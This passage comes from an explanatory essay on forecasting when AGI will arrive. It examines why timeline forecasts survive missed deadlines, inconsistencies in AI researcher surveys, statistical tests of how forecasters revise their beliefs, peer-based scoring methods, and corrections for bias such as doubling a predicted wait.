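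The filing and METR's finding both draw on the company's internal data, so the filing does not independently confirm the finding, and both could be wrong in the same way. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the doubling look more dramatic than it was, both to METR and to everyone who relied on its finding.

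### Asking machines and guessing at peers

Forecasters can now also consult language models, but asking several adds limited information because the models tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026) found that their forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of forecasts. Spiro found only weak signs that the errors were spreading to human crowds.

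People can also misjudge the consensus they defer to. In a 2025 survey about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, AI experts misjudged the median forecast of their own group. An expert who adjusted their forecast towards what they believed their colleagues thought would have moved it towards the wrong number. The survey doesn't show whether experts also misjudge one another's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it is a reason to ask colleagues for their forecasts before deferring to them.

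## Why do forecasts survive missed deadlines?

People can reasonably forecast for decades that AGI is 20 years away, because someone who thinks it has the same small chance of arriving every year should predict the same wait each time. Less innocently, forecasters excuse their misses or change what they mean by AGI, and people whose fortunes depend on one another may prefer to ignore bad news together. Research on political experts has documented such excuses well, but the evidence that they explain why AI forecasts survive is limited to scattered examples. Sceptics who keep expecting slow progress after repeated surprises can use the same excuses.

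### Always 20 years away

Suppose AGI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened before. The chance that it doesn't arrive in one year is 0.965, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.965^n. The median wait is the n at which this falls to one half:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.965 ≈ 19.5 years.

If AGI has a constant 3.5% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 20 years, and it is still about 20 years after a decade without AGI. The chance of waiting at least n more years is then 0.965^(10 + n) ÷ 0.965^10 = 0.965^n, the same as at the start. Someone who forecast 2020 in the year 2000 should therefore forecast 2040 in 2020, without necessarily having made a mistake either time. Three 20-year waits in a row would pass without AGI about 12% of the time.

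The argument is much weaker for short waits. Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. If it had had an even chance of arriving each year, the probability of ten misses in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

A constant chance also implies a very wide range of arrival dates. At 3.5% a year, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 65. Only about 18% of the probability falls between 15 and 25 years from now, so the argument can't justify being fairly sure that AGI would arrive in that window. Armstrong reduced each prediction in his collection to a single year, so the cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead doesn't show how sure the forecasters were.

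Nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI, and each year without it is a reason to lower the estimate. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) presents a model that does this. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of someone who starts with a chance of 1 in 100 a year. After 100 years without AGI, they should lower it to 1 in 200 if they held the first estimate loosely, or to 1 in 110 if they held it ten times as firmly. If they held it loosely, their median wait grows by one year with every year that passes. Someone with a median wait of 20 years in 2000 should then have had one of 40 years by 2020, which moves their forecast to 2060, rather than the 2040 they would get by keeping the wait at 20 years.

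A forecaster may still have good reason not to lengthen the predicted wait, because some years contain more attempts than others. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system as one attempt. This gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4% when each calendar year counted as one. Neither calculation includes how close existing AI is to AGI, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2021.

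A predicted wait that stays the same counts most heavily against forecasters who say they know what remains to be done. Suppose someone said in 2000 that AGI needed four more advances, each taking about five years. If two of them have arrived by 2020, the predicted wait should have fallen to ten years. If the forecaster still says 20, they have either added advances to the list or now expect each one to take longer, and they should be able to say which. New evidence should also sometimes bring predicted dates forward, as it did for the AI Futures Project in 2026.

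### What experts say when they are wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and asking them about the ones that failed. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts who were wrong defended their beliefs. Three of their defences are common in arguments about AI.

Some experts said that only the timing was off, and Geoffrey Hinton said much the same about his forecast for radiologists. Rodney Brooks expected the press to be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, and a defender of his could also say that the end is still coming. This defence is reasonable if the event happens soon after the deadline, but it can be used indefinitely if no new deadline is set.

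Other forecasters said that the predicted event had nearly happened. When an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei about his forecast that AI would write 90% of code, he replied that it already did on many teams at Anthropic. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* calls the forecast "dead wrong". People whose forecasts were too low can also say they were nearly right. For example, the contestants who underestimated AI's first-year score on MATH could blame the timing of Google's announcement.

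The third defence is that the conditions for the forecast were not met. Michael Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality who writes as Valentine, predicted a version of this defence in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*. If the events of *AI 2027* didn't happen, people could argue that the scenario had prevented them by going viral. A commenter who expected superintelligence around 2035 made a more sceptical forecast that allows a similar defence, that "LLMs (as we know them now)" would stall before 2028. If language models keep improving, the commenter can say that they are no longer the kind that existed in 2025.

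A condition on a forecast is more convincing when it is stated in advance, as with the AI Futures Project's assumption of the fastest feasible development or the ban on calculators in Steinhardt's contest.

Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, but people apply them selectively. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, that experts often excused their own failed forecasts as near misses, but almost nobody offered others the same excuse. Some also claimed to have made "the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for such excuses, but the experts who relied on one big idea still did worse than the others. People who had begun by thinking they were good forecasters ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

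### What counts as AGI?

Forecasters can dispute that a forecast failed, and then they don't need an excuse. Suppose one person predicts AGI by the end of 2027 and another says it is decades away. At the end of 2027, AI can do most office work but can't run a kitchen. The first person can say this is AGI, the second can say it plainly isn't, and neither has to change their mind.

People who expect AGI soon sometimes treat a forecast for an easier milestone as a forecast for a harder one. In mid-2025 the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" was January 2027. One of Valentine's readers observed that people worried about AI mostly cited this forecast as evidence that experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and rarely mentioned that weakly general AI is a different milestone.

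Sceptics can set a bar that is very hard to reach. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* requires AI to adapt to new problems and produce new ideas as well as people do, and to be as reliable as people even at tasks they get right 99.999% of the time. An AI that failed at one in a thousand of those tasks would make a hundred times too many mistakes to qualify, however much work it could do.

Another sceptical post, *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, praises a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 for showing how AI differs from ordinary people, but treats it as a minimum requirement rather than a test of AGI. Low scores therefore support the sceptic's view, but high scores would do little to refute it. This is consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But unless the sceptic also names a sufficient test, AI can keep passing tests without settling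 the argument.

Replacing the word "AGI" with a description of AI's effects may not help much. Toby Ord suggested thresholds such as the point at which AI could take over from humanity. A commenter on Forethought's essay replied that people would argue for years about whether AI had reached that point, as they already do about AGI.

### When a group prefers not to know

Sometimes a whole organisation ignores warnings that any member could have understood. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers an explanation in which everyone sees the same bad news about a shared project and each person decides whether to face it or explain it away, without copying or learning from the others. Facing the news lets them stop wasting effort, but ignoring it lets them stay hopeful until the outcome arrives.

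Suppose that a flawed project will lose each member 1 unit if everyone keeps working on it, while a sound one would gain each member 1. Members get 40% of their gain or loss from their own work and 60% from other people's, and working costs 0.2. Projects are sound 80% of the time. Hope and dread about the outcome matter 55% as much as the outcome itself. When news arrives that the project is flawed, a member's total payoff depends on what everyone else does:

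| | Member faces the news | Member ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else faces it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Everyone else ignores it | −0.93 | −0.87 |

If everyone else accepts the news and stops work, a member who does the same loses nothing. A member who ignores the news spends 0.2 and loses 0.4, a total of 0.6, which is more than the 0.55 they gain from false hope.

If everyone else ignores the news, a member who faces it loses 0.6 through other people's work and another 0.33 from dreading the loss, a total of 0.93. A member who ignores it spends 0.2 and loses 1 but gains 0.33 from hope, a net loss of 0.87. (The hope is weaker here because someone who habitually ignores bad news knows there is a 20% chance the project is flawed.) Ignoring the news is slightly better, so nobody wants to be the first to face it, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

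Denial spreads this way only when other people's mistakes do harm. If their misplaced optimism helps, as it might in a sports team, the bad news is less painful and easier for each member to face. Denial also spreads more easily when members can't leave, and it tends to spread from managers to workers, because a worker can lose their job through a manager's delusion, while a worker's excess effort does the manager little harm.

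Bénabou's examples include NASA, Enron and the banks that failed in 2008, but no AI companies. He cites a study in which middle managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the market. This suggests the managers believed their own optimism, rather than knowingly selling bad investments. But when he wrote the paper, nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole company or market.

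AI companies meet several of the assumptions. Many employees own shares in their company, which could ruin them all by building too many data centres. But skilled AI staff can easily move to a rival, and they regularly see test scores and revenue figures that are hard to explain away.

The investor version of the model fits half-built data centres and shares in private AI companies better than publicly traded shares, because it assumes that investors can't sell early or bet on a fall. If demand for AI disappoints, each investor who keeps building pushes prices lower. That makes further building less profitable, but it also increases the loss that other investors would have to admit on what they already own. Denial spreads among investors when the second effect is stronger.

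The model fits research communities worst. A researcher who wrongly believes that AGI is near may waste their own career, but the mistake does colleagues little direct harm and may even attract funding to the field. The model also predicts that people deny whatever they dread, so those who fear that AGI will be a catastrophe would comfort themselves by wrongly thinking it is far away.

### Should people reconsider in 2028?

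In a post, Valentine proposed a deadline for people preoccupied with AI catastrophe. They should pause and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it had in mid-2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Valentine suspected that some of the alarm came from old emotional pain, which people projected onto AI and then reinforced in one another, and predicted that by 2028 they would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but AGI was still just around the corner.

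Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, objected that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of the forecasts people had registered. Valentine had heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years and hadn't known this, but feared that waiting a decade would only give everyone more time to avoid the question.

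In the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, about a year later than he had estimated a year earlier. Someone joked that things would be fine if this trend continued, since AGI would never arrive.

Other readers suggested tests that depended less on mood. One thought it made more sense to reassess around 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow by about 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then. Another thought signs of a slowdown could appear by 2027 or 2028, if companies showed no willingness to build five-gigawatt training systems or if the AI of 2027 was not much better than the AI of 2025. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that people match the date to their own forecast, so that only those who expected the end in 2027 would have to relax in 2028.

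These tests are better than Valentine's because they could show that a particular forecast was wrong. Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". AI has since solved two Millennium problems, so its abilities in 2028 will hardly resemble those of 2025, but readers could still disagree about whether the situation feels the same. Another commenter pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence for longer timelines, but would be little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence would be when it arrived.

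The discussion also produced an explanation of why Valentine had heard mostly early dates. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that also expected AGI around 2027, each had its own website, and surprising predictions attract more attention. Habryka agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines, but thought this was justified because people need to act now if AI is coming soon. Another reader replied that this reason wasn't what made short forecasts popular. Even if short forecasts deserve extra attention, their popularity is unlikely to give them the right amount. Readers should correct for that popularity before deciding how much extra weight the urgent cases deserve.

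This kind of attention can make a forecast seem to survive its deadline even when nobody has defended it. Suppose ten people each predict a different year from 2027 to 2036, and journalists always quote the earliest date that hasn't passed. The public will hear that AGI is a year away every year from 2026 to 2035, although none of the ten has changed their forecast. To learn whether forecasters keep moving their dates, a reader therefore has to follow individual forecasters rather than headlines.

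### Sceptics who stay late

Forecasts of slow progress can also survive repeated surprises. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gives an example from company revenue. Businesses that already earn several billion dollars a year almost never double their revenue the following year, so a slowdown seemed a safe assumption. In 2025 OpenAI grew by around 200% to 300% and Anthropic by around 800%, but a sceptic could dismiss Anthropic's growth as a smaller company catching up. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by 81 over a year.

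It was reasonable at first to expect growth to slow, and eventually it will, because no company can keep growing at that pace. But Hinton also used "eventually" as his defence. A sceptic who predicts a slowdown every year needs to say when it will come and what would show that it hadn't come.

Some sceptics should change their estimates slowly, because they start from a very low probability. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gave AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Suppose someone starts at exactly 1 in 1,000 and sees a result that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to only 1%. A second independent result of that strength would take it to 9%, and a third to 50%. They could rationally remain doubtful after two such results, but not after five.

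How much a surprising result should change someone's forecast also depends on what they think the result measures. Bouchard argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and that today's models merely acquire a large set of skills very slowly. On that view, even a famous proof is weak evidence that AGI is near, but a model that learned new skills from as few examples as a person needs would be strong evidence. The argument can be refuted as long as such a model would change Bouchard's mind.

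Other people who expected AI late now expect it much sooner. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier. If their dates keep getting earlier, the researchers are probably still reacting too little to each surprise.

Bénabou's model can also produce shared gloom. In an earlier version of his paper, he applied it to fatalism and collective resignation, in which a group convinces itself that nothing can be done. The model doesn't explain scepticism about AI well, though, because one sceptic's mistake rarely does another much harm. Reputation is a simpler explanation, since a critic who has spent years calling AI overhyped has as much to lose by changing their mind as an enthusiast who has spent years promising AGI.

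## How can bias be measured when few forecasts come due?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast's deadline passes. Until then, researchers can look at forecasters' records on short-run questions, check whether their answers to related questions agree, study how their forecasts change, score forecasters against one another, or run forecasting models on old data. These methods can expose inconsistent or careless forecasting years in advance, but none of them can show on its own whether dates for AGI are too early or too late.

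### Short-run questions as stand-ins

If people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over thirty, an outsider could adopt the AGI dates of those who have been accurate lately. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament on existential risk partly to look for such a link. Once the first 38 questions had resolved, it divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

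The most accurate short-run forecasters had much the same views about long-run risk as everyone else, so giving them extra weight would hardly have changed the group's estimates. This doesn't show that they are bad at long-run forecasting. Nobody knows the long-run outcomes yet, so the institute could only compare participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs.

The tournament may also have been a weak test. The average scores of its most and least accurate kinds of participant were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and anyone's score on a few dozen questions depends partly on luck. If luck caused three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that is statistically significant among 169 people. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

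The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. Otherwise, the question will barely distinguish the two groups, because the experts gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

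### Two questions that should agree

Forecasts can be checked for consistency before any outcome is known. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and asked them in two ways when machines would surpass people at everything (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Some respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than a human worker. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt.

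An occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three of AI Impacts' surveys up to 2023, it was more than 60 years later:

| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
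| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If respondents understood the questions as written, at least one of the two dates from the 2023 survey, 2047 and 2116, must be wrong by 34.5 years or more, whenever the machines arrive. The check doesn't show which one, so someone who thinks researchers are too optimistic can treat 2116 as the researchers' considered view, and someone who thinks they are too pessimistic can do the same with 2047.

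Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Another possible cause is that only the task version told them to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Some may also have read the occupations question as being about adoption, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes the question as requiring economic deployment, so at least one respondent probably did too.

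The gap also lets people choose which date to repeat. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found evidence that the task date had been reported much more widely than the occupation date, which made the surveyed researchers look more optimistic than their answers as a whole. Combining the two versions gave a 50% chance by 2073, which is a fairer summary but still a compromise between two answers that can't both be right.

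### A year or a probability?

The form of the answer matters as well. For each milestone, AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the other half for the chance after fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. These two formats ask about the same curve from different sides, but Adamczewski's figures for the median answers differ widely:

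| Question | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% after 20 years | 30% after 20 years, 50% after 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70 | 10% after 50 years |

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers about tasks. The curves reached a 50% chance after 17 years for people who gave years and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 weights both groups equally because nobody knows which format produces better forecasts. A survey that used only one format would have reported a date several years earlier or later, even if its respondents were equally well informed.

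Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question. The estimates were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and have probably thought more about the subject, so their answers may depend less on how the question is asked.

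Wording effects show how unsettled people's forecasts are, but not whether those forecasts are too early or too late. They also make surveys harder to compare. If respondents give years in one survey and probabilities in the next, the median forecast can shift by more than a decade even though nobody has changed their mind.

### What revisions can reveal

A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expect next month's evidence to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it now.

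Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. A report due next week will either raise this to 50% or lower it to 10%. For 20% to be the right estimate today, the chance that the report raises it must be 25%, since 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, over any period,

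expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p(1 − p).

In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After the report it is either 0.25 or 0.09, which averages 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13, so the expected fall is 0.03. The squared change in the forecast is either 0.3² = 0.09 or 0.1² = 0.01, which averages 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03, the same amount. Uncertainty falls to zero once the outcome is known, so the squared changes along the way should add up to 0.16 on average.

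The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty always equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), where p is the original probability and p′ is the revised one. If p′ averages p, this difference averages zero, so the two sides match on average. The test is attractive for AI because it can be run without knowing the outcome or what evidence the forecaster saw.

If forecasts move more than the fall in uncertainty justifies, this suggests that forecasters overreact to news, and too little movement suggests that they underreact. Augenblick and Rabin tested forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found 20% more movement than was justified. In a large sports-betting market, the movement in prices almost exactly matched the fall in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact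 to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If people who forecast AI progress do the same, they will overreact to minor product launches and underreact to real breakthroughs, but neither study tested them.

Some bad forecasters pass the test. Someone who says 20% every year and ignores all news shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so the two match exactly. The test can also miss a steady drift. Suppose a forecaster always lowers their estimate by ten points, from 80% to 70% on half of the questions and from 20% to 10% on the other half. The first half shows too much movement and the second too little by the same amount, so the forecaster passes overall.

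A simpler test would catch this forecaster. Changes in a forecast should average out to zero over many questions, but theirs average minus ten points. Forecasters probably started out too optimistic if they regularly lower their estimates of the chance that AI will reach milestones by fixed deadlines, and too pessimistic if they regularly raise them.

### Why one run of revisions proves little

A rational forecaster may revise the forecast on a single question in the same direction for years. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of reaching a milestone within ten years, and the chance of arrival is the same in each year. If it hasn't arrived after one year, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 18.2%, after two years to 16.3%, and so on down to zero. In four cases out of five, the milestone won't arrive, and the forecaster will have lowered the estimate ten times in a row. In the fifth, the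 estimate will jump to 100%, which offsets the small cuts across all five cases.

The same reasoning can justify repeatedly moving a forecast to an earlier date. A forecaster who thinks AI progress might stall should move their date slightly earlier each year that it doesn't. An observer who sees only those years may suspect that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence.

Large swings are more suspicious, but a single question still needs many of them. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, the squared changes on a question that starts at 20% must add up to about 2.2 before a statistician can reject rationality at the usual 5% level, which would take about 25 swings of 30 percentage points each. They suggest using their main test only when the squared changes across all questions add up to at least 3, which takes about 19 resolved questions that start at 20%. Even 19 may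 not be enough for AI, because one new model can change the answers to all of them at once.

### The 13-year drop

Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The forecast for every task had moved by only one year in the previous six. These shifts alone don't show that researchers had ignored the evidence until 2022 or panicked in 2023.

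The test can't establish either, because it applies to probabilities, not dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected dates. A date has no fixed upper limit, so a small change in the chance of a very long delay can move the expected date a long way. To test dates, a researcher would also need to know how uncertain each forecaster was.

The drop looks much smaller as a probability. In 2022 the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023, by Adamczewski's figures, their combined curve reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 56% by 2060, and the true figure is probably a little higher because the curve flattens over time. A rise of six points adds only about 0.004 to the sum of squared changes, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.25.

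Other answers moved less. The year by which researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task moved from 2029 to 2027. Of the 32 narrower milestones in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of those milestones were already expected within ten years, so they had less room to move.

The two surveys also had different respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two had opinions very similar to everyone else's. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out between the surveys, which gave researchers a good reason to change their minds. The drop would be better evidence of slow updating if researchers' probabilities kept rising on many unrelated questions.

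*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods are not fully independent. Survey respondents and traders had seen many of the same new AI models, so part of the agreement comes from counting the same news more than once.

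### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters may put little effort into a question if nobody will check their answer for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying them for how well they predict other forecasters' answers. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and rewards each person for getting close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

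They tested the idea on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group of participants could win $100 for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prize by lottery.

| Reward | Participants | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
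| Closeness to the truth | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |

Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as predicting the truth. On a second measure, which also scored the participants' ranges, predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse but still beat the lottery. The superforecasters scored −0.87, so they were a good target. Nobody knows whether any panel would be a good target for forecasts about AGI.

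Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement with an example in which three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and the prize would be the same. If one forecaster always does the careful work and the other two know it, they must do it too in order to win. But this solution assumes that careful forecasters reach the same answer and that the answer is right.

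The method also rewards people for repeating a bias they expect others to have. Suppose a forecaster believes AGI will arrive in 2045 but expects the other group's median to be 2032, because its members all read the same report. The forecaster earns the most by answering 2032. Karger and colleagues reply that an organiser can choose forecasters with strong records, whom nobody would expect to be biased. That is less reassuring for AI, where superforecasters gave low probabilities to most of the test scores that AI went on to achieve.

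The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. People score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and they score extra for accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 people say whether AGI will arrive before 2035. Everyone predicts that 25% will say "yes", but 40% do. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. In Prelec's theory, this scoring encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" should expect that answer to be more common than others predict, and therefore expect to score higher by giving it.

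This calculation doesn't use the date on which AGI arrives. If all 40 people said "yes" because of one flawed chart, they would earn the same score. The truth serum may help reveal forecasters who hide an unpopular view, but it can't correct a sincere mistake that many forecasters share.

### A vote mistaken for a probability

Problems can arise when a question asks forecasters to predict other people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP, its panel of AI experts, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at that time as the best match for reality. On average, the experts said 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". The institute's 2025 report presented these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

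Two experts can predict the same share of votes for an outcome while giving it different probabilities, so a predicted share can't be read as a probability. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. A second expert is certain that progress won't be rapid but thinks 30% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, so both experts answer 30%.

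Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, uses an Icelandic volcano to illustrate the problem. A survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say the volcano has erupted. The experts will all agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%. If the organiser scores answers by squared error, the best answers are 51% and 49%, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey.

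A coauthor of the report initially defended calling the figures probabilities, citing work on reciprocal scoring. A panel vote at least lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. After further criticism the institute corrected the wording, and by early December 2025 the report described the figures as expected shares of the panel. The experts' own probabilities remain unknown because nobody asked for them.

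Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected much less had to choose "slow" anyway, and the list may have made rapid progress seem more normal. The same author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Whether the scenarios shifted people's answers is unknown, since testing this would require a second version of the question with different scenarios.

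In its 2026 question about AGI, the panel instead forecast the probability that most panellists would agree that AGI existed by a given date. The panel could be wrong about whether AGI has arrived, so this probability may differ from the probability that AGI exists by that date.

### Running a model on the past

Some forecasts come from explicit models, which researchers can backtest, meaning test on historical data. For example, a researcher could give a model of AI progress only the data available at the end of 2022, record its forecast for 2023, and compare that with what happened. Repeating this for later years gives a series of signed errors. If the model keeps predicting progress too early, it is probably too optimistic about the near future.

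*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of independent validation as one of the field's main weaknesses. It recommends that researchers independent of the AI companies systematically compare influential models' predictions with outcomes.

Hindsight makes a backtest easy to pass. A modeller who already knows that progress sped up in 2024 can choose a formula that allows for it. Even an honest modeller who tries 20 unrelated formulas, each with a 5% chance of fitting the past well by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. A sensible method can also fail a backtest through bad luck. For example, a forecasting model fitted to data from before reasoning models existed would probably have forecast test scores that were too low.

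A backtest can check only the parts of a model for which past data exist. Researchers can compare a forecast time horizon with METR's measurements, but they have no data on the time horizon an Automated Coder will need.

Publishing a model's forecasts in advance removes the problem of hindsight. If METR's findings at Anthropic are right, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model underestimated how much AI would be speeding up progress by November. Its date for the Automated Coder could still be too early.

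## Which corrections help, and when do they make forecasts worse?

A correction for bias helps only if it fits both the forecaster and the quantity being forecast. The same rule can move a company leader's predicted date closer to the truth and a survey's predicted date decades further from it. Corrections for shared sources and incomplete records are safer because they don't assume forecasts lean early or late, but few researchers have tested them on AI forecasts. AI systems can now forecast everyday events about as well as skilled people, but they have done much worse on scientific advances.

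### Doubling the wait

Early forecasts of human-level AI predicted it too soon, but doubling the wait in every AI forecast to correct for this can make some forecasts worse. In the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd, a wait of 30 years. Doubling that wait gives 2084. AI solved such a problem in September 2026, so doubling would have increased the error from 28 years to 58.

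The same doubling rule would have improved some company leaders' forecasts. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months, but Anthropic took 14 to 18 months to reach that level. Doubling his forecast to 12 months would have cut the error from 8–12 months to 2–6 months. Doubling Geoffrey Hinton's five-year forecast for radiologists would also have made it more accurate.

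Doubling a forecast wait reduces the error only if the true wait is more than one and a half times the original forecast, which is the midpoint between the original and doubled forecasts. Eric Schmidt's 12-month forecast about AI mathematicians took about 14 months to come true, so doubling it would have turned a forecast two months too early into one ten months too late. For leaders' short-range forecasts, widening the forecast into a range, as Todd does by reading "six months" as six to 18, is safer than always doubling it.

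A correction can also go out of date. In February 2026 *AI 2027*'s writers estimated that progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, but by November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures differ, but anyone who had used the February figure to correct the forecast of AI's effect on research would have moved its date later instead of earlier.

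Levermore's grading of the 2016 survey is a rare direct test of such rules on AI forecasts. Lengthening all the researchers' predicted waits made their score worse, and so did shortening them, because some milestones came earlier than predicted and others later.

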